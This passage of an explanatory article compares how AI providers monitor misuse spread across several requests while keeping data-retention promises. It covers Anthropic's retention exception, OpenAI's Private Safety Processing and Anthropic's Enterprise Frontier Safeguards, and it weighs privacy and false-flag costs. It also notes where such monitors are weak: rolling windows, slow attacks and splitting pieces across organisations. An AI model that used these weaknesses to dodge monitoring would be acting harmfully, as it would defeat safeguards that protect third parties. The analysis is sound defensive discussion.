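Storing history conflicts with the promise of zero data retention, which many business customers rely on. Under that promise, the provider keeps neither prompts nor answers after it processes a request, so a monitor can check each interaction as it happens but can't compare it with earlier ones.

In June 2026 Anthropic made an exception to this promise. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* states that the company keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. The change affected organisations with zero-retention agreements but not users of consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already stored for safety purposes. In a risk report that August, the company called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests, but acknowledged that it could "pose real risks to our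 business success", as Axios reported.

A week later, OpenAI took the opposite position in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It promised to keep the zero-retention option and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related interactions. The company acknowledged that its existing safeguards for zero-retention customers judge each interaction separately, and that some serious risks appear only when several are viewed together. In September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without retention until the system was ready.

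| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | In the customer's own cloud storage |
| What reads it | Automated systems | Automated systems, over a rolling window of traffic |
| What the provider's staff see | The category and severity of an alert | No conversation content |
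| What the customer gets | The full alert | A case file without prompts or answers |
| Latest published status | In tests with early customers in August 2026, with a wider release planned for September | In public beta since November 2026 |

The two designs show that a monitor can use stored history without giving the provider's staff access to it. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so how well the designs detect split tasks is unknown. A rolling window of traffic may share the weakness that Brown and colleagues found in a rolling window of queries, though a window that covers all of a customer's recent traffic is much harder to fill than one that holds 30 queries.

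Anthropic sends alerts to the customer, whose own staff investigate. This suits a bank that wants to find a stolen password, a dishonest employee or an agent acting beyond its instructions. When the customer is the attacker, an alert protects other people only if someone outside the organisation can act on it. OpenAI's design allows for this, since OpenAI receives the type of risk and can use it to decide on enforcement. Separate storage for each customer probably makes it harder to link pieces that an attacker sends through two organisations.

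### Privacy and false accusations

Keeping long histories creates risks even when the provider means well. A year of someone's questions can reveal an illness, a legal dispute or an unannounced business deal, and theft or a court order can expose anything the provider has kept. Customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may read privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports, so only the customers' own staff could act as human reviewers.

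An operator can reduce the exposure by deleting text after a fixed period, but that also limits how slow an attack the monitor can detect. If the pieces of a task arrive a week apart, 30 days of history contains at most five of them. The operator could instead keep only scores or short summaries, but then retrieval by shared aim can't show a guard the earlier queries.

Wrongly flagging a user also does more harm than wrongly flagging a message. When a message filter makes a mistake, the user loses one answer, but the buffer design that Brown and colleagues tested denies all of a flagged user's later requests. Security researchers, nurses and crime writers are especially likely to be flagged, since their ordinary work fills a buffer with suspicious queries. Innocent users can also far outnumber attackers among those flagged. If 100 of a service's million accounts belong to attackers, a monitor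 that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people.

Because fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, the operator has reason to respond in steps. It can send the flagged user's sensitive requests to a stronger classifier or ask for verification, and suspend the account only after a review. But a review requires the underlying conversations, which the provider's staff cannot read under zero retention. OpenAI expects customers to investigate alerts in their own systems and to share relevant content if they want to appeal. An innocent customer must therefore give up some of the privacy it contracted for to show that a flag was wrong.
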